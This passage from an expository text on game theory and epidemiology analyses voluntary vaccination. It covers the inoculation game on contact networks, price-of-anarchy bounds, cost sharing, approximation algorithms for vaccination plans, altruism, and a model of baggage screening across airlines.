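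Imitation could also explain why uptake took four or five years to reach its lowest point in that scare and in the later one over the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Uptake would probably have fallen faster if parents had responded to the news independently. Bauch and Bhattacharyya (2012), in *Evolutionary Game Theory and Social Learning Can Determine How Vaccine Scares Unfold*, suggest that refusal had to spread from parent to parent.

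Whether imitation raises or lowers uptake depends on how people do it. In Xin and colleagues' model, each person compares last season's cost with that of one randomly chosen person. If the first person's cost was higher by d, the probability of copying the other is

1/(a + e^(−bd)).

Here b measures how strongly people respond to the difference in cost. In most earlier models, a = 1. Suppose b = 1, R0 = 1.5, vaccination costs 1, and infection costs 12.

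| Rule | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Imitation with a = 1 | 20% |
| Nash equilibrium | 30% |
| Imitation with a = 100 | 33%, just below the threshold |

With a = 1, vaccinated people often meet someone who skipped the vaccine and stayed healthy, and they tend to copy that person. They give too little weight to the rare but much larger loss from infection. With a = 100, people seldom copy anyone, but they are almost as willing to copy someone who did slightly worse as someone who did slightly better. The small cost of vaccination therefore hardly deters them, and they almost never copy someone who caught the disease.

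Xin and colleagues call this open-mindedness. They cite laboratory experiments in which a more general version of the copying rule best fits people's behaviour, but these involved a prisoner's dilemma, not vaccination. The result shows that imitation could bring coverage close to the optimum, but gives little reason to expect that it will.

### The evidence from smallpox

In Bauch and Earn's model, voluntary vaccination can never eradicate a disease if the vaccine has any downside. Perisic and Bauch (2009), in *Social Contact Networks and Disease Eradicability under Voluntary Vaccination*, point to smallpox as a counterexample because it was eradicated even though vaccination was voluntary in many places. They suspected that the model goes wrong by assuming everyone mixes with everyone. A disease that spreads through close contact mostly threatens the family, friends and neighbours of those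 who already have it, and these people have a much stronger reason to get vaccinated than the average risk in the population would suggest.

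## Vaccination on a contact network

When everyone mixes with everyone, each person's vaccination matters equally. On a contact network, which maps who can infect whom, one person may be the only link between two groups, and vaccinating that person protects each group from infections in the other. Individual decisions can then fall much further short of the social optimum than in Bauch and Earn's model, where the cost ratio R0/(R0 − 1) doesn't depend on population size.

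### The inoculation game

*Inoculation Strategies for Victims of Viruses* (Aspnes, Chang and Yampolskiy, 2005) proposed a simple game of this kind, in which n people (or computers) are joined by links. Each decides in advance whether to pay C for perfect protection. An infection then starts with one person at random. If that person is protected, nothing happens. Otherwise the infection spreads along the links, except that protected people neither catch it nor pass it on. Everyone infected loses L.

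Taking the protected people out of the network leaves the *attack graph*, which may consist of several separate pieces, called components. An infection that starts in a component reaches everyone in it and nobody outside it. In a component of k people, each member therefore has a probability k/n of infection and expects to lose Lk/n. Together they expect to lose Lk²/n, so the social cost is

C × (number of people protected) + (L/n) × (sum of k² over all components).

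Because the sizes are squared, cutting a component of 100 people into two of 50 halves the expected loss.

An unprotected person gains by buying protection if Lk/n is more than C, which means that k is greater than the threshold t = Cn/L. A set of definite choices is therefore an equilibrium if it passes two tests:

- No component has more than t members.
- Any protected person who gave up protection would end up in a component of at least t members.

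The optimum has smaller components than this. Suppose one member of a component of k people buys protection and the rest stay connected. That person's expected loss falls by Lk/n. The other k − 1 people are now in a component of k − 1 instead of k, so their combined expected loss falls by L(k − 1)/n. The total gain is L(2k − 1)/n, almost twice the private gain. So no component at the optimum can have more than (t + 1)/2 members, unless it has only one. If protecting that person also splits the component, the others gain even more.

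Protection here blocks all infection, so people's choices are substitutes. Some games of substitutes have no pure equilibrium, as the ring of Ann, Ben and Cleo showed, but the inoculation game always has one. Aspnes and colleagues proved this by counting the people in components larger than t and subtracting the people in the other components. Whenever somebody lowers their own cost by changing their choice, this number falls by at least 1. It always lies between −n and n, so the changes must stop within 2n steps.

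Finding the best or worst pure equilibrium is NP-hard, though, and so is finding the social optimum. In the games of complements described earlier, by contrast, two quick runs were enough to find the best and worst equilibria.

### A star of 100 people

Suppose one person, the hub, is linked to 99 others, who are not linked to each other. Let C = L = 1, so t = 100.

If nobody has protection, everybody is in one component of 100 and is certain to be infected, so the social cost is 100. This is an equilibrium, because protection costs each person exactly as much as it saves. If only the hub has protection, the other 99 people are in components of one, and the social cost is 1 + 99/100 = 1.99. The price of anarchy is therefore about 50. For a star of n people it is about n/2, and Aspnes and colleagues showed that on any network it is at most a constant multiple of n.

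Protecting only the hub is also an equilibrium at this price, so the price of stability is 1. If C rises to 1.01, that equilibrium disappears, because protection then costs more than infection and nobody will buy it even if infection is certain. The only equilibrium has a total cost of 100, while protecting the hub would bring the total to 2, so the price of stability is then 50 as well.

| Price of protection, C | Worst equilibrium | Best equilibrium | Optimum | Price of anarchy | Price of stability |
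|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 1.49 | 1.49 | 34 | 1 |
| 1 | 100 | 1.99 | 1.99 | 50 | 1 |
| 1.01 | 100 | 100 | 2.00 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 2.99 | 33 | 33 |

Oren, Schapira and Tennenholtz (2013), in *Pay or Play*, give a similar example in which the price of stability grows in proportion to n. They also prove that the inoculation game always has a pure equilibrium that is *Pareto efficient*, meaning that no other set of definite choices would make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. This is a weak guarantee. In the star at C = 1.01, protecting the hub would save the other 99 people a total of 98 but cost the hub an extra 0.01, so the equilibrium costing 100 is Pareto efficient.

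It would also be easy to fix, since paying the hub slightly more than 0.01 would reduce the social cost from 100 to 2. A price of stability of 50 therefore measures how much people lose without outside help, but not how much help they need.

The hub in this star would also buy protection if it cared slightly about its contacts, giving each one's cost about a ten-thousandth of the weight it gives its own. In *On the Windfall and Price of Friendship*, Meier, Pignolet and colleagues (2011) found that such concern for direct contacts never makes the worst equilibrium worse, although caring more does not always help more.

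At prices below 1, both good and bad equilibria exist, and which one people reach can depend on who decides first. Suppose C = 0.5 and nobody has protection at the start. People decide one at a time in random order, then reconsider until nobody wants to change. If the hub is among the first 50 to decide, it buys protection and everyone else ends up without it, at a total cost of 1.49. If 50 others decide before the hub, they all buy protection, which leaves the hub in a component of 50 with no reason to buy it, and the total cost is 50. Each outcome has probability one half.

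The hub has no stronger motive to vaccinate than anyone else in this game, because every member of a component has the same risk. In reality, a person with 99 contacts is usually more likely to catch a disease than a person with one, and might be more willing to get vaccinated.

The table also shows that cheaper protection does little to reduce the ratio. DiCicco, Poskanzer and Reichman (2023) prove in *Inoculation strategies for bounded degree graphs* that a star has an equilibrium costing Cn at any price between L/n and L. The same is true of any network in which all positions are alike, such as a ring. Halving the price halves the cost of this equilibrium, but the optimum may be cheaper too. If the price falls from 1 to 0.5 only because a government pays the other half, the bad outcome with 50 people protected costs 75 in total, including the government's share.

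### How the shape of the network limits the loss

A star is an extreme case, since one person has a link to everybody. DiCicco and colleagues proved that if nobody has more than Δ contacts, the price of anarchy is at most of order √(nΔ). Chen, David and Kempe (2010), in *Better Vaccination Strategies for Better People*, a paper mainly about approximating the optimum and about altruistic players, had stated this limit without proof. The argument is short, and it is simplest with C = L = 1:

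1. Anybody can buy protection for 1, so no equilibrium costs more than n.
2. Protecting m people leaves at most mΔ components, because each protected person was connected to at most Δ of them.
3. For a given number of components, the sum of squares is smallest when they are all the same size. The expected loss from infection is then about n/(mΔ).
4. The optimum therefore costs at least about m + n/(mΔ). This is smallest when m = √(n/Δ), which gives 2√(n/Δ).

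Dividing n by this gives a price of anarchy of at most about √(nΔ)/2. For 10,000 people, the limit is about 71 if nobody has more than two contacts, 158 if nobody has more than ten, and 500 if nobody has more than a hundred. The limit doesn't depend on C or L, because both the worst equilibrium and the optimum scale with whichever is smaller. (The paper's exact formula for the cheapest possible optimum has a −1 that should be −2. As printed, it gives slightly over 2 for the star of 100, whose optimum is 1.99. The order of the result is unaffected.)

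DiCicco and colleagues also show that some networks reach this order of loss. One such network has about 2√(n/Δ) junctions, each with Δ roads leading to other junctions, and everybody else lives in a line along the roads. Protecting the people at the junctions cuts the network into separate roads of equal length, which is the ideal case in steps 2 and 3.

The next table compares four networks of 10,000 people, again with C = L = 1.

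| Network | A good choice of whom to protect | Social cost | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | The hub | 2 | 5,000 |
| Ring | Every 100th person | 198 | 50 |
| Square grid, 100 by 100 | Four full rows and four full columns | 1,124 | At least 8.9 |
| Everyone linked to everyone | Any 5,000 people | 7,500 | 1.33 |

In all four cases, the worst equilibrium leaves everybody unprotected and certain to be infected, for a social cost of 10,000. The ratios differ only because the optimum differs. A high price of anarchy in this game therefore means that a planner could do especially well by protecting a few people to break up the network, not that people do especially badly when left alone.

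Every tree, meaning a connected network without loops, contains a person whose removal leaves no piece with more than half the people. By repeating this on the pieces, a planner can protect a number of people of order √n and leave components of at most √n people. When C is at least L, the price of anarchy for every tree is therefore at least of order √n. For planar networks, which can be drawn on a flat surface without any links crossing, the corresponding minimum is of order n^(1/3). A square grid has a price of anarchy of exactly this order, a result that DiCicco and colleagues credit to earlier work.

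In a random network, by contrast, where each pair of people has the same chance of a link and the average person has more than one contact, the price of anarchy almost certainly stays below some constant however large the network grows. The network has a large, densely connected core with no weak points, so even the best plan has to protect a fixed share of the population or leave a fixed share exposed to one large outbreak.

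In *Existence Theorems and Approximation Algorithms for Generalized Network Security Games*, Kumar, Rajaraman and colleagues prove that the price of anarchy is at most of order 1/α, where α is the network's *vertex expansion*. A network has vertex expansion α if every group of up to half the people has at least α times as many outside contacts as members. In a large ring, half the people can have only two outside contacts between them, so α is tiny and the bound is very high.

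### Infections that spread less easily

In the basic game, a single infected contact is enough to infect an unprotected person. DiCicco and colleagues also consider an infection that starts with two random people and spreads only to those with at least two infected contacts. In the star of 100, everyone except the hub has only one contact, so they can be infected only if the infection starts with them. With C = L = 1, the social cost is 2.98 whether or not the hub is protected, so individually rational choices no longer cause a loss.

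Adding a second hub makes the price of anarchy grow in proportion to n again. Suppose the two hubs are linked to each other and each of the other 98 people is linked to both. Any two infected people will then infect everybody, so the cost is 100 if nobody is protected. Protecting both hubs costs 2 and leaves the others with a 2% risk each, for a total of 3.96. The price of anarchy is therefore about 25.

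Kumar and colleagues instead limit how far the infection can travel. If it reaches only the direct contacts of the first person infected, the price of anarchy is at most Δ + 1 when everybody has the same costs. This bound can be very loose. For the star of 100 with C = L = 1, the bound is 100 but the actual ratio is 1.5, because an infection that starts outside the hub now goes no further than the hub.

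Pure equilibria always exist if the infection can travel only one step or any number of steps. For every limit in between, some networks have no pure equilibrium, and deciding whether a given network has one is NP-complete. In Kumar and colleagues' example, the infection can travel two steps in a network of nine people. Protection is so expensive for six of them that they never buy it. The other three, A, B and C, buy it if the infection could reach them from more than a certain number of starting points, counting themselves.

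Suppose this number is 7.5. If none of the three has protection, each can be infected from all nine starting points and wants to buy it. If only A has it, C can still be infected from eight and buys it too. A would then be exposed to only seven without protection, so A gives it up. B is now exposed to eight and buys protection, C gives it up, and so on in a circle. If all three have protection, each would be exposed to only five without it and wants to stop. (The paper sets the number at exactly 7, which leaves somebody indifferent and, by its own definition, does allow an equilibrium. Anything between 7 and 8 avoids the problem.)

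In simulations with limits of this kind, people who took turns improving their choices often failed to reach an equilibrium, so the failure also occurs outside specially designed networks. When a disease or virus usually dies out after a few steps, people's choices about protection may never settle down.

### Sharing the cost of protection

When protecting one person helps many others, the others may be willing to pay for it. In *Cost Sharing in the Aspnes Inoculation Model*, Collins (2011) lets each player contribute to anyone's protection, which takes effect only if the contributions add up to its cost C. In the star at C = 1.01, everyone could pay about a hundredth of the cost of protecting the hub. If anyone refused, the protection would fail and that person would certainly be infected.

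Collins's example is a ring. Suppose it has 10,000 people, with C = 1 and L = 4. The optimum is to protect every 50th person, for a total cost of 392. Without cost sharing, no protected person would choose to stay protected, because anyone who gave up protection would join a component of only 99 people, far below the threshold of 2,500. The best pure equilibrium protects just seven people, at a total cost of about 5,710.

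With cost sharing, each protected person and the 49 people nearest to them can split the price. An unprotected person pays 0.02 and expects to lose another 0.0196 to infection, a total of 0.0396. If they refused to pay, two components would merge into one of 99 people, and their expected loss would also be 0.0396. They therefore gain nothing by refusing, and the optimum becomes an equilibrium. In general, Collins found that cost sharing can reduce the cost of the best equilibrium by a factor of order √n.

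Everyone who pays in this equilibrium without being protected is indifferent between paying and refusing, so the equilibrium is fragile. Collins points out that protecting slightly fewer people solves this. If the planner protects about every 52nd person, a contributor who refuses to pay is strictly worse off, and the total cost hardly changes.

A bigger difficulty is that all the old equilibria are still equilibria. A person acting alone would have to pay at least C to protect someone else, and could protect themselves completely for C. A group stuck in a bad equilibrium would still need to agree on whose protection to buy and who should pay.

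Contributors must also be people who would otherwise be in the same component as the person they are paying for. In the ring, 49 neighbours must contribute for each protected person, and each must believe that their own 0.02 is decisive. Real neighbours would probably doubt this, especially if someone else could make up a missing payment.

### What the ratios mean for ordinary networks

A price of anarchy of order n comes from the worst equilibrium on the worst network, so by itself it is a poor guide to a school or a village. Measured networks are a better guide. *The Vaccination Game on Networks* (Tjikundi and Broom, 2025) reports the average number of contacts per person, and how much it varies between people, for several networks of recorded face-to-face contacts.

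These figures are enough to bound the price of anarchy. A component of k people has at most k(k − 1)/2 links, so a network with many links must keep some large components unless the planner protects many people, or people with very many contacts. The variation in contacts limits how many links a few people can account for.

| Network | People | Average contacts | Price of anarchy is at most about |
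|---|---|---|---|
| Village in Malawi | 86 | 8 | 10 |
| Primary school, one day | 236 | 50 | 5 |
| Conference | 403 | 47 | 9 |

For the star of 100, the same calculation gives the true ratio, 50. The limits for the measured networks hold for any C and L, though the true ratios may be much lower. These limits assume that the infection passes along every recorded link. If a disease passed along only some of them, it would in effect spread on a network with fewer links, and the limit would be higher.

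Kumar and colleagues simulated two kinds of artificial network, one with links between nearby points on a plane and one in which a few computers have very many links. They drew each computer's cost of protection at random between zero and L, then let owners take turns improving their choices until they reached an equilibrium. When the infection could reach only direct contacts, the equilibrium cost at most 1.3 times as much as the optimum. When the infection could travel any distance, the equilibrium cost about 7 times as much.

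The figure of 7 may be too high, because the optimum was too slow to compute and the comparison used a lower bound on its cost instead. The networks in that test also had no more than about 140 computers. But the price of anarchy could be higher, because the test used equilibria that the owners happened to reach, not the worst ones. Together, the simulations and the measured networks suggest that single-digit ratios are more typical than ratios in the hundreds, but this conclusion is tentative because it rests on a handful of small networks.

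The shape of the network also affects how many people get vaccinated. Tjikundi and Broom extend Bauch and Earn's model to networks and assume that people know the average risk but not their own. In the Malawi village, when r is below about 0.39, equilibrium coverage is higher than in a well-mixed population with about the same average number of contacts. When r is above that, coverage is lower. A likely reason is that a few well-connected people keep the disease spreading even when coverage is high, while many others have so few contacts that the average risk is never very large. Tjikundi and Broom don't calculate the social optimum, so their results don't show how much worse off free-riding leaves the population.

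People can do worse than in the worst equilibrium, because they may not reach an equilibrium. To apply the test k > t, a person must know the size of their component, which depends on the choices of strangers many steps away. *The Evolutionary Price of Anarchy* (Chatterjee, Schmid and Schmid, 2019) studies players who see only how their direct contacts are doing. These players tend to copy contacts who are doing better, and occasionally change at random. The population then never settles permanently, and the states it spends most time in are not always equilibria. In some cases, the long-run average cost is significantly higher than in the worst equilibrium.

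## Chen, David and Kempe: a good vaccination plan and people who may refuse it

In the star of 100 people, vaccinating the hub cuts the social cost from 100 to about 2. To do the same on a real network, a health authority would have to work out whom to vaccinate, and those people would have to agree. *Better Vaccination Strategies for Better People*, by Chen and colleagues, gives a fast method for finding a plan whose cost is within a known multiple of the lowest possible. It also limits the damage if people who care somewhat about others refuse the best plan.

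### Why the best plan is hard to find

Finding the best plan is NP-hard, which can be shown with the costs that Meier and colleagues use in a related proof, C = 1 and L = 2n/3. If two linked people are both unvaccinated, vaccinating one of them costs 1 and prevents an expected loss of at least 2. The best plan is therefore the smallest set of people that includes at least one end of every link. Finding that set is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard.

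Researchers have instead looked for fast methods guaranteed to find a plan that costs at most some multiple of the best one. Aspnes and colleagues found a method whose multiple grows like log² n. At each step, it looks for an efficient way to split each remaining piece of the network, then carries out the most cost-effective split. The best guarantee before 2010 was of order log^1.5 n. Chen and colleagues improved it to log z, where z is the number of people with whom the outbreak could start.

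| Guarantee | 10,000 people | 1,000,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| log² n | 85 | 191 |
| log^1.5 n | 28 | 51 |
| log z, if anyone can start the outbreak | 9 | 14 |
| log z, if only ten people can | 2 | 2 |

These figures leave out a constant that differs between methods, so they show only how the guarantees grow. In the inoculation game anyone can start the outbreak, so z = n. If a disease can arrive only with a few travellers, z is much smaller, and the guarantee doesn't get worse as the population grows.

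### Vaccinating fractions of people

Chen and colleagues got their result by solving a linear program, then using a technique called region growing to turn the solution into an actual vaccination plan. The details below are reconstructed from standard methods and may differ from the paper's.

A linear program minimises a weighted sum of numbers that must obey simple linear constraints, and computers can solve very large ones quickly. The trick is to let the program vaccinate fractions of people:

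1. Give each person v a number x between 0 and 1, the fraction of that person to vaccinate.
2. For each possible starting person s, find the route from s to v with the smallest total of x, counting both ends. Call this total the distance from s to v.
3. If the distance is 1 or more, count v as safe from an outbreak that starts with s. If it is less than 1, count v as infected to the extent of 1 minus the distance.
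4. Choose the fractions that minimise C times the sum of all the x, plus L times the expected number of infections counted this way.

If every x is 0 or 1, this total equals the social cost. Allowing fractions cannot raise the minimum, so the program's minimum is at most the social cost of the best actual plan.

Suppose three friends all know each other, and C = L = 3. The best real plan vaccinates one or two of them, at a total cost of 7. The program half-vaccinates all three, which costs 4.5. The vaccination along any route between two friends then adds up to 1, so nobody can infect anybody else. Each friend is still half-exposed to an outbreak that starts with them, which adds 1.5. The program's total is therefore 6, which is 1 less than the best real plan.

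### Turning the fractions into a plan

Nobody can half-vaccinate a person, so the next step is to round the fractions. Region growing treats them as distances on a map:

1. Pick a person with whom the outbreak could start, and draw a region around them containing everyone within some radius below 1/4.
2. Choose the radius at which the people on the region's edge cost least to vaccinate, compared with what the program spends on vaccination inside it.
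3. Vaccinate everyone on the edge, then remove the region and its edge from the map.
4. Repeat with another possible starting person until none are left.

An outbreak can't leave the region it starts in. Each person in a region is less than 1/4 from the centre, so any two are less than 1/2 apart. In the program's solution, each is therefore at least half-infected by an outbreak starting with any other. Even if everyone in the region catches the disease, the expected loss is at most twice the loss in that solution.

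The number of vaccinations is harder to limit. As the radius grows, the program's spending inside the region rises at a rate equal to the cost of vaccinating everyone on the edge. Each region has an account that starts with 1/z of the program's total spending on vaccination and adds the spending inside the region. If the edge always cost more than 4 ln(z + 1) times the amount in the account, the account would grow by a factor of more than z + 1 before the radius reached 1/4. But the account can't exceed z + 1 times its starting value, even if the region covers the whole network. So at some radius below 1/4, the edge costs at most 4 ln(z + 1) times the amount in the account.

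The regions don't overlap and there are at most z of them, so their accounts add up to at most twice the program's spending. The vaccinations therefore cost at most 8 ln(z + 1) times the program's spending on them, which is where the log z comes from.

With ten possible starting people, that multiple is about 19, and with 10,000 it is about 74. These multiples would hardly reassure a health authority, but they are worst-case limits, and a planner can also use the program to check a particular plan directly. For the three friends, the program's answer is 6, so a planner who found a plan costing 7 would know that its cost was at most 17% above the best possible.

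### Uncertain infections and imperfect vaccines

These guarantees assume that vaccines always work and that infection passes along every link between unvaccinated people. *Preventing Epidemic Spread Using Leaky Vaccines* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), by a different Chen, relaxes both assumptions. It describes the problem as generally open when infection passes along a link only with some probability. Rigorous guarantees exist only for certain kinds of random network.

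They also show that an imperfect vaccine can change who should get it. In their example, an outbreak starts with one person who has two neighbours. One neighbour leads to a group of 1,000 people and the other to a group of 100, and the authority has two doses. If the vaccine always works, the authority should vaccinate both neighbours, and nobody else gets infected. If each dose works only half the time, that plan results in about 550 infections on average. Giving both doses to people along the path to the larger group results in about 350, because both doses must fail before the disease reaches the 1,000.

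Their method also starts with a linear program, run on many random samples of which doses work and which links transmit. The program assigns each person a fraction. The method multiplies this fraction by a factor of order log n and vaccinates the person with the resulting probability. On suitable networks, this keeps infections close to the minimum achievable with a given number of doses, but may use more than that number by a factor of order log n.

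### People who turn the vaccine down

Plans like these often rely on a few well-connected people. Wells, Klein and Bauch point out in *Policy Resistance Undermines Superspreader Vaccination Strategies for Influenza* that models of targeted vaccination generally assume such people will always agree to be vaccinated. In the star, the hub would be better off refusing the vaccine whenever it costs more than an infection.

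Chen and colleagues therefore study an authority that can recommend a plan but can't enforce it. People base their decisions on their own cost and on the social cost multiplied by a factor β. The *price of opting out* is the social cost after people leave the best plan, divided by the social cost of that plan. Chen and colleagues prove that this ratio is at most 1/β.

The following argument, also a reconstruction, gives exactly this limit if people weight their own cost by 1 − β and society's cost by β. Society's cost includes their own, so they count their own cost in full and everyone else's at a rate of β. With β = 0.1, a person would pay up to $10 to spare others a total loss of $100.

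1. A person refuses only if (1 − β) times their own saving is more than β times the rise in social cost. Each refusal therefore raises social cost by less than (1 − β)/β times what the refuser saves.
2. Nobody can save more than C by refusing, because C is all the vaccine would have cost them.
3. Each person can refuse only once, so the refusers together save at most what the plan spends on vaccination. That is no more than the plan's total cost.
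4. The social cost therefore ends up at most 1 + (1 − β)/β = 1/β times the cost of the plan.

This argument still holds if the plan is not the best one. If the authority's plan costs twice as much as the best plan and β = 0.1, refusals can raise the cost to at most 20 times that of the best plan.

### How bad refusals can get

The ring of 10,000 people from the discussion of cost sharing illustrates the limit. With C = 1 and L = 4, the best plan vaccinates every 50th person, at a total cost of 392. The next table shows the worst possible outcome if those 200 people decide one at a time whether to accept vaccination, knowing who has already refused.

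| β | Highest social cost after refusals | Price of opting out | Limit, 1/β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,996 | 25.5 | None |
| 0.01 | 5,000 | 12.8 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1,032 | 2.6 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 392 | 1 | 2 |

With β = 0.1, early refusals do little harm, and people refuse freely. As the unvaccinated stretches of the ring get longer, each new refusal would expose more people, and eventually the remaining vaccinated people prefer to stay vaccinated. The damage is well below the limit but still large for people who care this much about strangers.

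On other networks the limit is almost reached. Suppose a million people live in 320 separate stars of 3,125 people each, with C = L = 1. Vaccinating every hub costs 321 in total, including the remaining infections. With β = 0.1, every hub would refuse, because the vaccine costs the hub almost 1 more than it saves in personal risk and spares the others only about 9.8, which the hub counts at a tenth. The social cost then rises to 3,125, or 9.7 times the cost of the plan, so no general limit can be much lower than 1/β.

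The argument also requires people to take earlier refusals into account. If all 200 people in the ring decided at the same moment, each expecting the others to accept, they would all refuse at β = 0.1. Everyone would then catch the disease, at a total cost of 40,000, which is 102 times the cost of the plan. An authority that relies on people's altruism should therefore tell them how many others have refused, and perhaps let them change their minds.

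### Altruists can still get stuck

A good starting plan is essential, because the price of anarchy can stay of order n even when people are altruistic. Suppose 98 people are each linked to the same two hubs, with L = 1 and C = 2.5. If nobody is vaccinated, everyone is certain to be infected, at a total cost of 100. Vaccinating one hub would raise the total to 100.51, because the other hub would still connect everyone else. Even someone who cared about everyone else as much as themselves would therefore decline to be vaccinated first. Vaccinating both hubs would reduce the total to 5.98.

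If the authority starts by recommending the vaccine to both hubs and β is above about 0.016, neither hub refuses. The price of opting out is then 1, but the price of anarchy is about 17, because altruism makes people consider the harm they cause without solving the coordination problem.

Altruism can also leave the game with no pure equilibrium, although one always exists when people are selfish. In one example, an outbreak starts with one of 1,000 people, with L = 10,000 and β = 0.1. Ann and Ben each know everyone in two groups of friends, one of 11 people and one of 12, and are the only connection between the groups. Ann also lives with nine people who know each other. Ben also visits eight people who know nobody else. The other 958 people have no contacts.

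The table shows what the vaccine is worth to Ann and to Ben, counting each one's personal benefit plus a tenth of the benefit to others.

| | Worth to Ann | Worth to Ben |
|---|---|---|
| If the other is vaccinated | 330 + 710 = 1,040 | 320 + 719 = 1,039 |
| If the other is not | 420 + 617 = 1,037 | 420 + 625 = 1,045 |

If the vaccine costs 1,039.5, Ann wants it only if Ben has it, and Ben wants it only if Ann doesn't. Nobody else wants it at that price, so the game has no pure equilibrium.

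This is because Ben's vaccination affects Ann's motives in two opposite ways. It lowers her own risk, which makes the vaccine less useful to her. It also means her vaccination would fully separate the two groups of friends, which makes it more useful to others. The second effect is slightly stronger for Ann, and the first is slightly stronger for Ben. But this happens only at prices between 1,039 and 1,040, so the example doesn't suggest that missing equilibria are common. Refusals of a recommended plan always end anyway, because each person can refuse only once.

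### Caring only about friends

Most people care more about their friends than about society as a whole. In the model of Meier and colleagues, each person adds a fraction F of each direct contact's cost to their own. According to their main theorem, this concern never makes the worst equilibrium worse, but a higher F can help less than a lower one.

Their example is a star. With 100 people, L = 100 and C = 3.25, it gives the following results.

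| F | Worst equilibrium | Social cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everyone except the hub and two contacts gets vaccinated | 324.25 |
| 1/8 | Only the hub gets vaccinated | 102.25 |
| 3/4 | Everyone except the hub and one contact gets vaccinated | 322.50 |

With F = 1/8, if the hub stayed unvaccinated, two of its contacts would too, and protecting them is reason enough for the hub to get vaccinated. With F = 3/4, one of those two gets vaccinated to protect the hub. The hub then has only one unvaccinated contact to protect and no longer thinks the vaccine is worth having.

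This effect disappears in the star if people divide their concern among their friends, so that someone with many friends cares less about each one. The hub then has little more reason to get vaccinated than anyone else.

The main theorem has exceptions, at least if the network can consist of separate groups, as Meier and colleagues' definition allows. The proof starts from an equilibrium among friends and lets people give up the vaccine as selfish people would. It correctly shows that the first such change can't lower the social cost, but assumes that later changes can't either.

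Suppose 15 people form three groups of five. In each group, two connectors are each linked to the same three contacts, with no other links. Let L = 15, C = 12 and F = 1. If both connectors in each group are vaccinated, neither wants to go unvaccinated, because that would reconnect their three friends and harm them. The social cost is 27 per group. If everyone were selfish, nobody would get vaccinated, and the social cost would be 25 per group. With larger groups of 20 connectors and 20 contacts, the equilibrium among friends can cost over five times as much as the selfish one.

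Friendship seems to help more reliably in Meier and colleagues' simulations. On artificial networks with mostly local links and a few long ones, the average social cost fell steadily as F rose. Often the number of vaccinated people didn't rise, but those vaccinated were in more useful positions. The simulations always reached an equilibrium, though they typically took more than twice as many rounds as with selfish people.

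### When altruism does harm

Brown, Collins and colleagues, in *Individual Altruism Cannot Overcome Congestion Effects in a Global Pandemic Game*, found a more serious failure in a game about where to live during a pandemic. Crowded places have more infection, and sparsely populated ones are lonely. Total loneliness is the same in every occupied place, because where there are fewer residents, each is lonelier. The population's total loneliness therefore depends only on how many places people occupy.

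Selfish people may crowd together too much, but the total cost in their stable equilibria stays within a limited multiple of the optimum, while altruists can end up spread over any number of places, with no upper limit on the total cost. Suppose loneliness adds 0.1 to the total cost for each occupied place, and infecting the whole population adds 1. If altruists occupy 100 places, loneliness alone adds 10, whereas the total would be at most 1.1 if they all lived together. But an altruist who moves alone to another occupied place doesn't reduce the number of occupied places and slightly raises the number of infections, so each one stays put. Only a group moving together could empty a place, just as only two vaccinations together could separate the people around the two hubs.

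Brown and colleagues describe their result as a warning about partial altruism, but the altruists in their model count everyone's costs in full. Their result also seems to conflict with *Comparative Statics of Altruism and Spite*, which finds that more altruism can lower a group's total payoff only if the equilibria are unstable. The results probably differ because that paper follows an equilibrium as altruism gradually changes, while Brown and colleagues compare the worst equilibria of two different populations.

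Altruism can also lead to too much vaccination. Amann and Alyousuf (2026), in *Who Vaccinates When Others Matter?*, add altruists to their model of people who differ only in their loss from infection. With the same numbers as before, selfish people reach 55% coverage, while the optimum is 63%. If everyone has ten contacts of average vulnerability, altruists reach the optimum when they count each contact's loss at about 4% of its full value. If they count it at 10%, coverage rises to 74% and the total cost is 3.5% above its minimum, compared with 2.6% for selfish people.

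The excess probably comes more from how the model represents altruists' reasoning than from altruism itself. The model's altruists act as if staying unvaccinated would expose all their contacts to the same risk as themselves, although most of those contacts may be vaccinated. Altruists who counted only the infections they would actually cause wouldn't overshoot at such a low level of concern. Amann and Alyousuf also leave out any satisfaction altruists get from protecting others, and they acknowledge that including it could change the conclusion.

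In a mixed population, selfish people respond to altruists by getting vaccinated less. Total welfare can still rise as the share of altruists grows, but if a wholly altruistic population would vaccinate more than is optimal, welfare falls once that share passes a certain point.

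## Models fitted to data: airlines, smallpox and influenza

The examples so far have mostly used made-up numbers. Researchers have also applied these games to real data from airline reservations, disease records and surveys of people's beliefs. Each study assumes a rule for how people decide, so the gaps it reports between individual choices and the social optimum are predictions, not measurements. These gaps can change a lot with inputs that the researchers had to guess.

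### Baggage screening at 122 airlines

Kearns and Ortiz built a screening game from 35,362 flight reservations made on 26 August 2002, which covered 122 airlines. They had no data on luggage, so they made the risk of a bomb passing from one airline to another proportional to the number of passengers who changed from the first to the second.

The reservation data didn't include the cost of screening or the risk posed by each airline's own passengers, so every airline in the model has the same direct risk, p = 0.01, and the same relative cost, r = 0.009. An airline then gains from screening only if its risk of receiving a bomb from the other airlines is below 1 − r/p = 0.1, or 10%.

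In the simulation, each airline started with a random level of investment and repeatedly adjusted it in whichever direction lowered its own cost. Within 2,000 rounds, every airline had settled on full screening or none.

| Rank by size | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 1 to 13 | No screening |
| 14 to 33 | Full screening or none |
| 34 to 122 | Full screening |

The largest airlines receive so many transferred bags that screening their own isn't worth the cost. But when Kearns and Ortiz forced the three largest to screen in their model, all the others followed, whatever level they had started from. The fifth largest followed only after several others had. Once all the others were screening, the three largest would want to continue without being forced.

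Kearns and Ortiz didn't calculate the social cost, but their numbers imply a minimum for it. If all 122 airlines screen, each pays 0.009L. This is the social optimum, because an airline that doesn't screen expects to lose at least 0.01L to bombs in bags it checks in itself. In the simulated equilibrium, an airline that doesn't screen also faces at least a 10% risk from the other airlines, so it expects to lose at least 0.109L, which is 12 times the cost of screening. If only the 13 largest airlines don't screen, the total cost is at least 2.2 times the optimum.

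These results depend heavily on the scale of the risks, although Kearns and Ortiz, who admit that p = 0.01 is probably far too high, argue that only the relationship between the parameters matters. If p, r and all the transfer risks were a thousand times smaller, r/p would still be 0.9, but every airline's safety from the others would be above 0.999. All 122 would then screen without any encouragement.

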